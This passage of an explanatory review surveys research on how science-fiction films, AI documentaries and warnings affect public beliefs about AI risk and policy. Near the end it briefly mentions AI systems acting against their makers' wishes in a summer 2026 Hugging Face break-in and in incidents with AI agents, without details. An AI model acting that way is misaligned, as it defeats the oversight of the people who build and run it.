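They did find two smaller patterns, which point in opposite directions. Among people who regularly followed technology news, estimated support in the autumn, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 2.89 for science-fiction fans and 2.30 for non-viewers. Among the fans, however, it was 1.77 for those who often talked about technology with family, friends or colleagues and 2.65 for those who never did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the mostly favourable news coverage made friendly machines on screen seem more plausible, while conversations focused on the frightening ones.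 Together with a third pattern that didn't involve films, these explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation in support, and the team warns against making too much of them.

Survey respondents also gave the first thing that came to mind about AI. About 11% mentioned science fiction, but only 35 of the 1,936 people named the Terminator or Skynet, fewer than the 45 who named Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. Frequent viewers were more likely to mention science fiction but no more likely to mention dangers such as a machine takeover.

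*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 1,222 Americans conducted in the spring of 2020. About 19% said AI could take over the world, and 51% said it could replace human jobs. People who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe in a takeover. There were larger differences between people who thought AI on screen was realistic and those who didn't.

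| Belief | Screen AI is realistic | Screen AI is not realistic |
|---|---|---|
| I could have an emotional relationship with an AI | 42% | 15% |
| I am optimistic about the future of AI | 83% | 64% |
| AI can replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| AI can run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
| AI can take over the world | 24% | 19% |

The percentages are calculated from the counts in the paper, and the first two rows leave out people who took neither side. Nader and colleagues treat the difference in the last row as real, but with samples this size, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The other differences are too large to arise by chance that often. They still don't show that films changed anyone's mind, because someone who already thinks a person can love a program will find *Her*, in which a man falls in love with his operating system, realistic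 for that reason.

Viewers also don't believe everything they watch. About 54% of the respondents thought *Her* was realistic and 51% thought *I, Robot* was, compared with 35% for the Terminator films and 29% for *The Matrix*. In a discussion group the team held beforehand, one participant who had watched clips of Skynet expected a disaster, but not one like those in films. This person imagined a very clever system that was also extremely stupid in some way and ruined the world by accident while optimising a product, which is close to the paperclip example.

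### A whole film under controlled conditions

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two films. Twenty-nine saw *Robot and Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief with a failing memory befriends the robot that looks after him, and 27 saw *Safety Not Guaranteed*, about a man who says he has built a time machine. Afterwards, the students who had seen the robot film had a much clearer idea of what a care robot could do. The difference was 1 point on a five-point scale and had hardly shrunk two weeks later. But the groups differed by only 0.16 of a point in their willingness to use such a robot, which could easily be due to chance.

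Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect effect. The film gave students a clearer idea of care robots, students with a clearer idea felt that such robots fitted their own lives better, and those students were more willing to use one. Only the first of these links was tested by random assignment. The others are correlations, and students who already liked robots may have found it easier to say what robots are good for. If the film did raise willingness in this way, something else must have lowered it, since overall willingness hardly changed. The researchers suggest that understanding a robot better can also put people off.

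The two groups were almost equally absorbed in their films, averaging 5.18 and 5.21 out of 7. Students who were more absorbed in the robot film didn't respond to it more strongly, contrary to what transportation theory predicts, but 29 viewers are too few for a firm conclusion.

Science fiction may also persuade less than other stories do. Appel and colleagues describe experiments in which people read stories containing facts and then answered questions about the real world. The readers relied on what they had read, but less so when the setting was fantastic. They seem to have kept the invented world somewhat separate from their knowledge of the real one. However, people who read a short story about a robot found the robot less eerie than people who read a leaflet about it did.

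All of this is weak evidence about how *The Terminator* affects viewers, because Frank's robot is kind. Appel and colleagues say that a film in which technology punishes human arrogance might have had a more negative effect.

### Reminders and labels

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether reminding people of science-fiction films changes their views on autonomous weapons, and whether calling the weapons "killer robots", as campaigners do, has an effect. They published the experiment in 2018 and summarise it in an article for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of these weapons and which popular science-fiction films and series they had seen. Half of the sample got the film questions first, so that screen robots were fresh in their minds. In the sample as a whole, neither the reminder nor the name had a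 significant effect.

People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons than others. Asking about films first increased opposition further, but only among the keenest fans. This second result is better evidence of fiction's influence, because the researchers randomly chose the order of the questions but not who was a fan. It still needs some caution, because researchers who find no effect overall and then look at smaller groups will sometimes find one by chance.

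When respondents explained their opposition in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral or practical objections to letting machines decide whom to kill. Young and Carpenter conclude that Americans dislike the weapons themselves and aren't reacting to campaigners' language. That is a fair answer to the charge that campaigners are scaremongering, but it doesn't rule out that films influenced respondents. Most of them had probably seen killer robots on screen long before the survey, so another reminder would have had little effect.

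Pictures may have more effect when they match the accompanying message. Brewer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which members of their team combined images with short texts about AI. Support for AI was lowest among people who saw a menacing machine, such as Skynet or Ultron, with a text about technology out of control, and highest among those who saw a friendly robot with a text about progress.

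In the doctoral thesis *Attitudes toward robots*, Naneva (2021) tested the effect of presenting the same robots as fact or as fiction. All participants watched the same six-minute video from a European research project, which showed real robots helping elderly people. Half read that it was part of a documentary for a robotics conference, and half read that it was part of a short fictional film for a science-fiction festival.

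People who had read that the robots were real were more in favour of using them (3.79 against 3.24 on a five-point scale). They also had fewer negative feelings about interacting with robots in general. Anxiety about the robots in the video was about the same in both groups. So a helpful robot seems to impress people less if they think somebody made it up. Naneva didn't test dangerous robots, but if the same applies to them, knowing that Skynet is invented partly protects viewers of *The Terminator*.

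The result needs repeating with more people. Naneva analysed only 136 of the 230 participants, and excluded 70 of the others because they spent less than 18 seconds on the page with the description. That limit makes sense, but Naneva set it after seeing how long people had taken. A second experiment used pictures of fictional robots such as C-3PO and real ones such as Honda's Asimo. Attitudes were again more favourable to the real robots, but only in a reaction-time test of unspoken attitudes. In the first experiment, the difference had appeared only in what people said.

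### The imagination gap

For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students aged 19 to 23 in Budapest, half before ChatGPT came out (October 2021 to April 2022) and half after (October 2024 to February 2025). None of the students took a technical subject or worked in IT, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. The interviewers asked them to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and asked separately what they thought would happen.

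Students easily imagined bad futures. They described people fleeing from robots through burning cities, a dictatorship of machines, and humans with nothing left to do, as in *WALL-E*. Many first pictured a scene from *The Terminator*. About a third used a film as shorthand and expected the interviewer to fill in the rest. When asked to describe a very negative future, one student just answered, "Like the Matrix!"

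The descriptions of good futures were mostly short and vague. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap". One student hoped for much better healthcare and education and more security in every country. Others pictured robots that cook and wash the dishes, or a house that obeys spoken commands, which is hardly different from the present. Only three films or series were given as positive examples: *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*. Two of these are odd choices, since *Star Wars* is about a war and *Her* ends with the AI leaving the man who loves it.

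Films influenced the conversation far more than the students realised. Of the 60 students, 50 brought up science fiction without a prompt. Eight said science fiction hadn't influenced them, but seven of those eight had mentioned it. Students could refer to a film they hadn't seen because they knew its plot from jokes, pictures and friends. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one said. This supports the idea of templates. It also makes the 19% in the CBS poll who had seen none of the films a poor comparison group.

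The students could describe the end of civilisation in detail without expecting it to happen. Most thought the films contained some truth but greatly exaggerated it. Only two considered science fiction highly realistic, and six called it completely unrealistic. They thought the catastrophes were unlikely and 100 or 200 years away, but helpful household robots seemed achievable. One student first thought of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner*, then decided after some reflection that things wouldn't turn out like that.

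Surveys can easily confuse how worrying people find a story about AI with how likely they think it is. In *Scary Robots*, Cave and Coughlan presented eight common stories about AI, four hopeful and four pessimistic, to a representative sample of the British public. According to *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, a strong majority of the eight caused more concern than excitement, so at least one of the hopeful stories must have worried people. But a story can be worrying without seeming likely. In the American survey by Nader and colleagues, 49% of respondents were optimistic about the future of AI and 20% were pessimistic.

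The gap could matter even if hardly anybody believes the films. Vicsek and Pinter fear that distant robot wars draw attention away from present harms, and that people who can't picture a good future will have little say in shaping one. They also share Kelsey Piper's worry that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film plot. The study didn't measure any of these consequences. But the students' dates are a problem in themselves, because some researchers now see a serious risk of extinction within a decade, and someone who pictures the danger only as a robot war in 2150 has little reason to think about it now.

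Students in the second round relied less on films. Many had used ChatGPT or an image generator, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. Students in the first round often assumed that AI would never be truly creative, but few in the second round did. Some thought AI's rapid progress made the films more believable, while others thought the real systems showed how exaggerated the films were. A few had become more positive about AI in reaction to the gloom on screen. However, the two rounds involved different people, and the news about AI had also changed, so personal experience may not fully explain the differences.

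Sixty students in one city can't represent the public, as Vicsek and Pinter acknowledge. More importantly, the interviews don't show that films caused the gap. Bad futures may be easier to describe on almost any subject, because a disaster is a single event with victims, while a good future consists largely of things that don't go wrong. Readers preferred Dante's *Inferno* to his *Paradiso* before films existed. Researchers could test this by asking the same students to describe good and bad futures for something that films neglect, such as pensions. If the gap were just as wide there, films would be a poor explanation for it.

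Fictional templates also seem to matter less when people aren't asked for a description. Only 39 of Naneva's 136 participants had a particular robot or experience in mind when they filled in a questionnaire about robots in general, and 19 of those 39 mentioned a fictional robot. An interview of up to an hour about the distant future gives people many more occasions to think of a film.

### Why the correlations point both ways

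Riek and colleagues found that people who had seen more robot films liked robots better, while Young and Carpenter found that heavy viewers of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons. These results don't really contradict each other, since someone can like robots and still not want an army to let machines choose their targets. A more serious problem is that fans differ from other people before they see any particular film, so the films may not have caused these attitudes.

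Frequent science-fiction viewers can be more supportive of AI than non-viewers even if films have no effect on their views. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of technology enthusiasts want more development of AI, compared with 50% of everyone else, and that enthusiasts make up 80% of frequent science-fiction viewers but only 20% of people who never watch it. Support is then 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66% among frequent viewers and 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 50% = 54% among non-viewers. This 12-point difference is the same as the one in the University of Delaware's survey.

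If watching science fiction lowered each viewer's support by 5 points, frequent viewers would drop to 61%, still 7 points above non-viewers. A researcher who only compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that the films make people like AI more.

The same thing can happen in reverse. If people who distrust armies also watch a lot of science fiction, fans will oppose autonomous weapons more than others do, even if no film changed their minds.

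Researchers can adjust for such differences statistically, as Brewer and colleagues did, but only for traits they have measured. Their survey did not measure curiosity about the future, for example. Adjusting for too many traits can also mislead. If science fiction makes people trust scientists more, and that trust makes them support AI, then holding trust constant will hide a real effect of the films. Questioning the same people twice helps, because it compares each person's answers with their own earlier ones. But fans may still change their minds for reasons unrelated to films, such as what they read about new technology.

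### An experiment that would settle it

A stronger study would assign viewers to films at random, as Appel and colleagues did, but with far more people and several kinds of film. One group would see a story about an AI rebellion, another a story like *Colossus* in which a machine takes its orders too far, a third a film with a friendly machine, and the last an equally tense thriller without AI. Each group would need three or four different titles, because a single film may have effects that others of its kind don't. Less famous films would be best, since most people already know films like *The Terminator*.

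A common rule of thumb is that an experiment needs 16/*d*² people per group, where *d* is the smallest difference worth finding, in standard deviations (the usual spread of the answers). This gives it about a four-in-five chance of detecting such a difference. A small effect of 0.2 requires 16/0.04 = 400 people per group, or 1,600 across four groups. The experiment with *Robot and Frank* had roughly 28 students per group, which by the same rule was enough to detect only a difference of about 0.76 or more, a very large effect for one film. Testing whether fans react differently from other people would take about four times as many participants, even if half were fans.

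The researchers would first ask about AI a month before the screening, hiding those questions among others on unrelated subjects. They would ask again straight after the film, two weeks later and six months later. The later surveys should appear unrelated to the film, so that they don't remind participants of it. The researchers should ask how likely a loss of control is, when it might happen and why a machine would become dangerous, because a film could leave people's estimate of the risk unchanged but persuade them that the cause would be resentment. Participants would also describe a good and a bad future, and raters who didn't know which film each person had seen would score the descriptions for detail.

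Each route would produce different results. If a film works only by priming, the groups should differ on the first evening but not two weeks later. If it supplies templates, people's descriptions should change while their estimates of the risk stay the same. If it works by transportation, it should change beliefs lastingly, and the change should depend on how absorbed viewers were. People who become absorbed on their own may differ from the others in other ways too, so the researchers could test this by interrupting half of the screenings every ten minutes to reduce absorption.

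Testing for cultivation would require a longer experiment. Researchers could offer several thousand households a free year of either science fiction or crime drama, again chosen at random. They would have to compare all the households offered science fiction with all those offered crime drama, regardless of how much they watched. If they counted only the households that watched a lot, they would again be comparing fans with everyone else.

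Even this would show only how more science fiction affects people who have already seen plenty. Measuring how forty years of Terminator films have changed public opinion would require a similar country that never had them. Japan, whose fictional robots are friendlier, is the obvious comparison, but it differs from America in too many other ways to isolate the films' effect.

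## What factual films and warnings do to viewers' beliefs

Nobody appears to have published a randomised experiment on a documentary about AI, or even a survey that questioned the same viewers before and after one. Such documentaries should be easier to study than *The Terminator*, because most people have never seen one. The available evidence consists of audience figures, cost estimates, and tests of headlines, articles, short videos and a public talk. Studies of two older films, one about nuclear war and one about climate change, provide some indirect evidence.

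### How many people watch

*The AI Doc* took about $1.3 million in American cinemas, or roughly 110,000 admissions at $12 a ticket. *M3GAN* took about $95 million, more than 70 times as much. The documentary *The Thinking Game* has the largest reported audience. Google released it for free on DeepMind's YouTube channel on 25 November 2025, and it had close to 300 million views by the middle of January, according to Cohen (2026) in the *Wall Street Journal* article *There's a Hit Movie Set Deep Inside an AI Lab*.

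| Title | Reported audience | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| *The AI Doc* | $1.3 million | American cinema takings |
| *M3GAN* | about $95 million | American cinema takings |
| *The Thinking Game* | nearly 300 million | YouTube views in under eight weeks |
| *The Social Dilemma* | 38 million | Netflix households in the first 28 days |
| *We're not ready for superintelligence* (the *AI 2027* video) | 8.9 million | YouTube views by December 2025 |
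| The "MechaHitler" video | 2.7 million | YouTube views by December 2025 |

These figures can't be used as a ranking because they measure different things. A ticket represents one person, who usually stays to the end, while a YouTube view may last a minute, and one person can watch a video several times.

Netflix (2020) told its shareholders that 38 million households "chose" *The Social Dilemma* in its first four weeks. The company counted any household that watched for at least two minutes (Fortune, 2021). Total viewing would be 1.3 million hours if every household stopped at two minutes, and 60 million if all of them watched the full 94 minutes. A household may also be one person or a whole family, so the figure doesn't show how many people watched. Center for Humane Technology's *Awareness in Action* claims that the film has now reached more than 100 million viewers, but doesn't explain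 how they were counted.

Comparisons within one service are more reliable. The Streamable's *'Enola Holmes', 'The Old Guard', and 'Project Power' Saw 75+ Million Viewers* reported that hit thrillers and adventure films such as *The Old Guard* and *Enola Holmes* passed 75 million households in the same year, by the same two-minute rule. So *The Social Dilemma* reached at most about half as many households as a big fictional hit, which is very good for a documentary. Streaming seems to have narrowed the gap between the two kinds of film. TheWrap's *Kathryn Bigelow's 'A House of Dynamite' Explodes With 22.1 Million Views* reported that in one week of October 2025, the nuclear thriller *A House of Dynamite* had 22.1 million Netflix views and a documentary, *The Perfect Neighbor*, had 20.2 million.

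Viewing time is a better measure than views, though companies publish it less often. Viewers spent 1.4 million hours on the 35-minute *AI 2027* video on YouTube. That is about seven times the roughly 190,000 hours cinema audiences spent on *The AI Doc*, assuming everyone who bought a ticket stayed for all 104 minutes. The film's streaming audience is probably much larger than its cinema audience, since it has been on Peacock, Netflix and, according to Tom's Guide's *I cover AI for a living*, Prime Video.

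The total time people spent watching *The Thinking Game* is very uncertain. It is 5 million hours if the average view lasted one minute, and about 130 million if viewers watched the same share of the film as viewers of the *AI 2027* video did of theirs. Even the lower figure is more than three times the total for *AI 2027*. The most-watched factual film about AI is therefore probably the one that worries its viewers least, a friendly portrait of a company on that company's own channel.

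### Viewer minutes per dollar

Donors who pay for videos about AI risk would like to know what they get for their money. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, tried to work this out for YouTube channels and podcasts. GiveWell is a group that compares charities by how much good they do per dollar, and the two wanted a similar yardstick for AI safety. They multiply six numbers and divide the result by what the videos cost:

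Quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

The first three factors give the minutes people spent watching. "Audience" is 1 for an average person and higher for someone with more influence. It could reach a billion for a video that only the President of the United States watches. "Fidelity" measures how well a video conveys an important point, compared with the average Robert Miles video. "Alignment" runs from −1 to 1, depending on how much the person making the estimate agrees with the message.

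By this measure, good channels produce 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Advertising produces far fewer. A half-minute Super Bowl advert costs about $8 million and reaches 120 million Americans, or 7.5 minutes per dollar before any adjustment. Paying people the average global wage to watch would buy about 10 minutes per dollar.

The weights strongly affect the results. Abramovitch and Chen estimated that viewers had spent 31.6 million minutes on Robert Miles's videos and that the videos had cost about $1 million, which gives about 32 minutes per dollar. They gave his audience a weight of 12, which raises the result to about 380 weighted minutes per dollar if his message counts as fully aligned. The weight came from an informal survey of about 50 people, nearly all of whom thought of Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of him. These answers are a sensible reason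 to rate his audience highly, but they could equally justify a weight of 3 or 50.

The data were shaky too. Where creators didn't supply their own numbers, Abramovitch and Chen assumed that the average viewer watches 33% of a video. This is about right for explainers, but a podcaster replied that his most popular podcasts averaged 12%. His short videos had scored 18 minutes per dollar, but he got 389 using his own figures for viewing and costs. Abramovitch accepted that the data would contain errors but defended his cost estimate, because he counts unpaid work at the rate the creator would charge. A method that can give 18 or 389 for the same videos isn't ready to guide donations, and Abramovitch and Chen themselves didn't want it to cause large shifts in funding.

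80,000 Hours has better data for its own two videos. It spent roughly $160,000 on *AI 2027*, or 11 cents per hour of viewing, and $174,000 on the video about Grok and "MechaHitler", or 39 cents per hour. The second video cost more than three times as much per hour of viewing even though the team, style and budget were nearly the same, so one video's success is weak evidence of how well the next will do.

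The average view of *AI 2027* covered 29% of the video, or about 10 minutes, so at most 29% of views can have included all of it. The two endings, which show what the committee's choice leads to, come last. 80,000 Hours guesses that an hour of video is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. At the low end, 11 cents per hour of video becomes $33 for the equivalent of one reading hour. The organisation says it doesn't have good data on who is watching or whether the videos change what people do. Viewer minutes measure attention, and people can watch a video without changing their minds.

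### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of *The AI Doc* and similar films often object that talk of extinction distracts from the damage AI already does. Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued this in 2023. Hoes and Gilardi tested the objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three online experiments with 10,800 people, nearly all American and the rest British.

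Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about AI's present harms and a third about its benefits, while the control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would react to the content rather than the writing. In the first experiment, participants rated what AI is capable of causing. In the second, they rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how serious they would be. In the third, they rated capability, likelihood and seriousness.

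The table shows how far people who had read about extinction differed from the control group.

| Belief | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause an existential catastrophe (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI can cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Present harms are likely (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Present harms would be serious (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

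The headlines about extinction raised readers' ratings of that risk by 0.28 points, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up a single step on the scale. Most ratings of present harms also rose, whereas distraction would have lowered them.

The exception is the drop of 0.42 in May 2024. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions in advance, enough for three or four to appear to succeed by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Once they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the threshold. In June they asked a larger sample the same question and found a small change in the other direction, so the May result was probably chance. People in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

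This is the best experiment on factual warnings about AI, and it makes the distraction argument much less plausible as a claim about the public. A newspaper reader can easily worry about two things at once. But the argument also applies to editors, research funders and legislators, whom the experiment didn't test. Their space, money and time are limited, so attention to extinction can leave less for biased software. The experiment also measured opinions right after people read a few headlines, so it can't show how a feature film affects opinions or whether the change lasts a week.

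### Articles, videos and an evening at Harvard

In December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that campaigns on extinction risk, gave each of 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands a real article or video. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it more than articles did.

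In April 2023 the Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, 50 for each item. Before and after seeing an item, participants listed three events that could cause human extinction. After a piece from *The Economist*, 52% put AI higher on their list or mentioned it for the first time. Around 30% did so after the two items from Fox News. The average estimate of the risk rose by 4 to 11 points, with the largest rise after a *Time* article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky demanded a complete shutdown of advanced AI development.

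These tests had no control group, a serious weakness because priming could explain much of the increase. People who have just read about AI wiping out humanity will think of it when a survey asks about extinction, whether or not the article persuaded them. The Observatory didn't follow up with its participants, so nobody knows how much of the increase remained after a month. In 2023 it called for long-term studies and for tests of other formats, including podcasts and documentaries.

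The Observatory also concluded that trusted outlets are more effective, because far more participants trusted *The Economist* than Fox News. That may be true, but the two videos had different messages. The Fox video showed the White House responding to concerns about AI, while *The Economist* explained how to stop AI "going rogue". To test the effect of trust, researchers would have to show everyone the same video and change only the logo.

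A live event in March 2026 had a similar design. Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, answered questions and counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and then took questions from the audience. Of about 180 people in the hall, 89 completed a survey both before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI, developed largely unimpeded, causes extinction or something nearly as bad rose from 50% to 70%.

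The jump in the median makes the evening seem much more persuasive than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the survey recorded each range as its midpoint. The 40–60% range counted as 50% and the next as 70%, so the median could not rise from 50% by less than 20 points. The mean rose by only 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one.

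| How much people had heard about the risk before | Number | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The pattern in the table is more useful than the headline figure. Newcomers' views shifted most, and none of the self-described experts became more worried. But ten experts, two of whom changed their answer, are too few to show that the arguments fail with experts. The newcomers may have learned something, or they may just have had no counterarguments ready.

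The audience was unusual, since people who attend an event about human extinction from AI are likely to take the idea seriously already. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Soares also wrote, with one co-author, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which reports the survey. The paper discloses this and most of the other weaknesses, including the possibility that people felt some pressure to raise their answers. The cinema audience for *The AI Doc* probably had a similar bias, because few people buy a ticket for a documentary on a subject that doesn't interest them.

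These tests can't show whether the wider public is changing its mind. The Observatory has asked its open question about extinction in several surveys since 2022, each of about 300 Americans. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share who named AI unprompted rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% later in 2026. Some of the answers weren't serious, and the Observatory doesn't rely much on the 34% figure itself, but the rise since December 2025 is too large to be due to sampling error.

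*The AI Doc* came out between the last two surveys, but its cinema release can't have caused the change directly. Ten per cent of American adults is about 26 million people, more than 200 times the number who bought tickets. The film's streaming audience and publicity may have contributed, but the summer's incidents with AI agents made news everywhere in the same months, and the Observatory suspects that those incidents and the rapid progress of AI caused the change. With one survey before all these events and one after, nobody can separate their effects.

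### Which warnings make people act

People may believe a warning and still do nothing about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked for the messages most likely to make Americans sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 people. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set, so each message came up about three times per person. The researchers used these choices to rank the messages.

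Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and, last, existential risk. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups of the population, and rose as high as fourth out of six only among 18- to 24-year-olds.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain this with three ideas from psychology. People push away reminders of their own death, they underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and they find it hard to care about things unconnected to their own lives. All three explanations are plausible, but a ranking can't show which of them is correct.

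The method also makes the result look worse for extinction messages than it is. When people have to pick a best and a worst message, something has to come last even if they find all of the messages alarming. The test shows that messages about jobs did better than messages about extinction, but it doesn't show that extinction messages fail to alarm people. Three messages per theme are also very few, and a single odd one about AI as a therapist lowered the average for mental health.

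Jobs was the winning theme, but people in the team's focus groups rarely saw jobs as a political matter, though they cared deeply about them. Many thought retraining was their own responsibility, so someone who finds a message about jobs compelling may sign up for a course instead of writing to Congress. Children may be a better subject for a campaign, because all three messages about children did consistently well.

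*The AI Doc* combines the strongest and weakest themes, which the study tested separately. Roher asks, as an expectant father, whether humanity will survive. If Trippenbach and colleagues are right that people need a personal connection, this should work much better than a bare statement about extinction. Researchers could check this by testing two versions of the same trailer, one with the baby and one without.

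The message test and the headline experiments are largely consistent. Headlines about extinction make people somewhat more worried about it without reducing their other worries, which were stronger to begin with and remain the ones people would rather act on. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people struggle with the danger partly because nothing like it has ever happened. Both studies predate the summer 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which was far less serious than extinction but gave people an example of AI systems acting against their makers' wishes. The same test might therefore give different results now.

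### What *The Day After* changed

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film in which nuclear war destroys the area around Kansas City. It is scripted and acted, so it resembles a staged warning more than a documentary. Its makers called it a public service announcement. Overpeck (2012) recounts in *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* that supporters and opponents both expected it to turn the country against nuclear weapons. Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons obtained advance copies and organised viewing parties, while defenders of deterrence warned that the film would overwhelm people's judgement.

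Public opinion on a freeze hardly changed. Overpeck found that some viewers became politically active and some worried more, but others became more set in their views or were indifferent. The effect was probably small partly because so many people already supported a freeze, as many as eight in ten in some polls the year before. A film can't convert people who already agree with it, and this applies to the Harvard audience as well.

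Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film's broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards. Their questions covered more than policy. After the broadcast, people thought about nuclear war more, and their estimates of how likely it was had changed. They rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war lower and were less keen to survive it. They also felt less able to help prevent one. Yet more of them intended to take part in activities against nuclear war, especially those who had seen the film.

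That mixture is a problem for people who make frightening films. People who feel helpless usually do less, so the intention would probably fade unless a campaign gave them something to do. Schofield and Pavelchak didn't measure whether anyone followed through, and they surveyed viewers only once after the broadcast, so they couldn't tell how long the gloom lasted.

Many of the changes appeared in people who hadn't watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the weeks of publicity and argument around it. Other news may instead have changed everyone's views at once, since relations with the Soviet Union were extremely tense that autumn. If the publicity was responsible, comparing viewers with non-viewers would have missed most of the film's effect, because the publicity had influenced non-viewers too. The same problem would affect a study of any AI documentary that became a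 national event, though none has come close to an audience of 100 million in one evening.

Trippenbach and colleagues count *The Day After* as a success, which seems to contradict their claim that people tune out messages about mass death. They answer that nuclear war wasn't abstract in 1983. People had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and millions remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. This difference suggests that a film about AI should start from events viewers already know, as *AI Gone Wild* does.

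### A month and a year after *An Inconvenient Truth*

The climate documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006), in which the former American vice-president Al Gore gives a slide lecture, is closer in form to the films about AI. Researchers have also studied what its viewers did later, which they have not done for the AI films.

The psychologist Jessica Nolan surveyed cinema-goers before and after they saw *An Inconvenient Truth*. Afterwards they knew more about the causes of global warming, were more concerned and were more willing to reduce their own emissions. In a second study, Nolan found that after a month people often hadn't acted on their intentions.

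In *The Al Gore Effect* (2011), the economist Grant Jacobsen used sales of voluntary carbon offsets, rather than a survey, to measure the effect of *An Inconvenient Truth*. People who buy these offsets pay projects to cut emissions on their behalf. In the two months after the film's release, sales rose by 50% in places within ten miles of a cinema that showed it, relative to places farther away. Sales in the two groups had followed similar patterns at other times, so the rise probably wasn't just because the film was shown in towns with more environmentalists. But there was little evidence that people who bought an offset because of the film bought another one a year later.

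A good documentary can get some viewers to spend money, which is harder than getting them to give a higher answer on a survey, though the effect seems to have faded within a year. Viewers could buy an offset on their own, the same evening, for a few dollars, which helped. They can't buy a small amount of AI safety in the same way, and most of what *The AI Doc* asks for depends on legislators.

Jacobsen's method would suit *The AI Doc* fairly well, even though its cinema audience was small. The campaigners who recruit its viewers online could compare sign-ups near cinemas that showed the film with sign-ups elsewhere, then count how many of the people who signed up are still taking part in spring 2027.

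## How films have reached governments, campaigners and AI companies

A film can reach decision-makers without a mass audience. Two American presidents watched films about dangerous computers at Camp David, their country retreat, and later signed orders on related subjects.

If a decision came after a film, that alone is weak evidence that the film caused it. The link is strong if somebody clearly acted on the film and the decision would probably not have been made without it. Most known cases meet the first condition better than the second.

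| Film | What followed | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|
| *WarGames* (1983) | A presidential directive on computer security, 1984 | Strong for the president's question, moderate for the directive |
| *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) | An executive order on AI, 2023 | Weak |
| *The Terminator* (1984) and others | Arguments about a ban on autonomous weapons | Strong for how people talk, unknown for what states decide |
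| *Transcendence* (2014) | A public warning by four scientists | Strong for the timing, weak for the content |
| *Her* (2013) | OpenAI's talking assistant, 2024 | Strong for the marketing, weak for the decision to build it |

### Reagan's question

Lawrence Lasker, who co-wrote *WarGames*, had known the Reagans since childhood because they came to his parents' Saturday dinners. Shortly before the film's release, he rang Nancy Reagan's office and arranged a screening, he recalls in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*.

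Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. Four days later, at a meeting about a new nuclear missile with cabinet members, security advisers and 16 members of Congress, he put down his notes and told them the plot. According to *Dark Territory*, Fred Kaplan's history of cyber war, he then asked General John Vessey, the top US military officer, whether somebody could really break into the country's most sensitive computers. Vessey answered a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think". On 17 September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, the first presidential directive on computer security.

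According to Kaplan, the question set off 15 months of memos, studies and meetings that ended in the directive. The question itself is well documented, with exact dates and a room full of witnesses. Whether it led to the directive is less certain, because officials had already been working on the problem for years.

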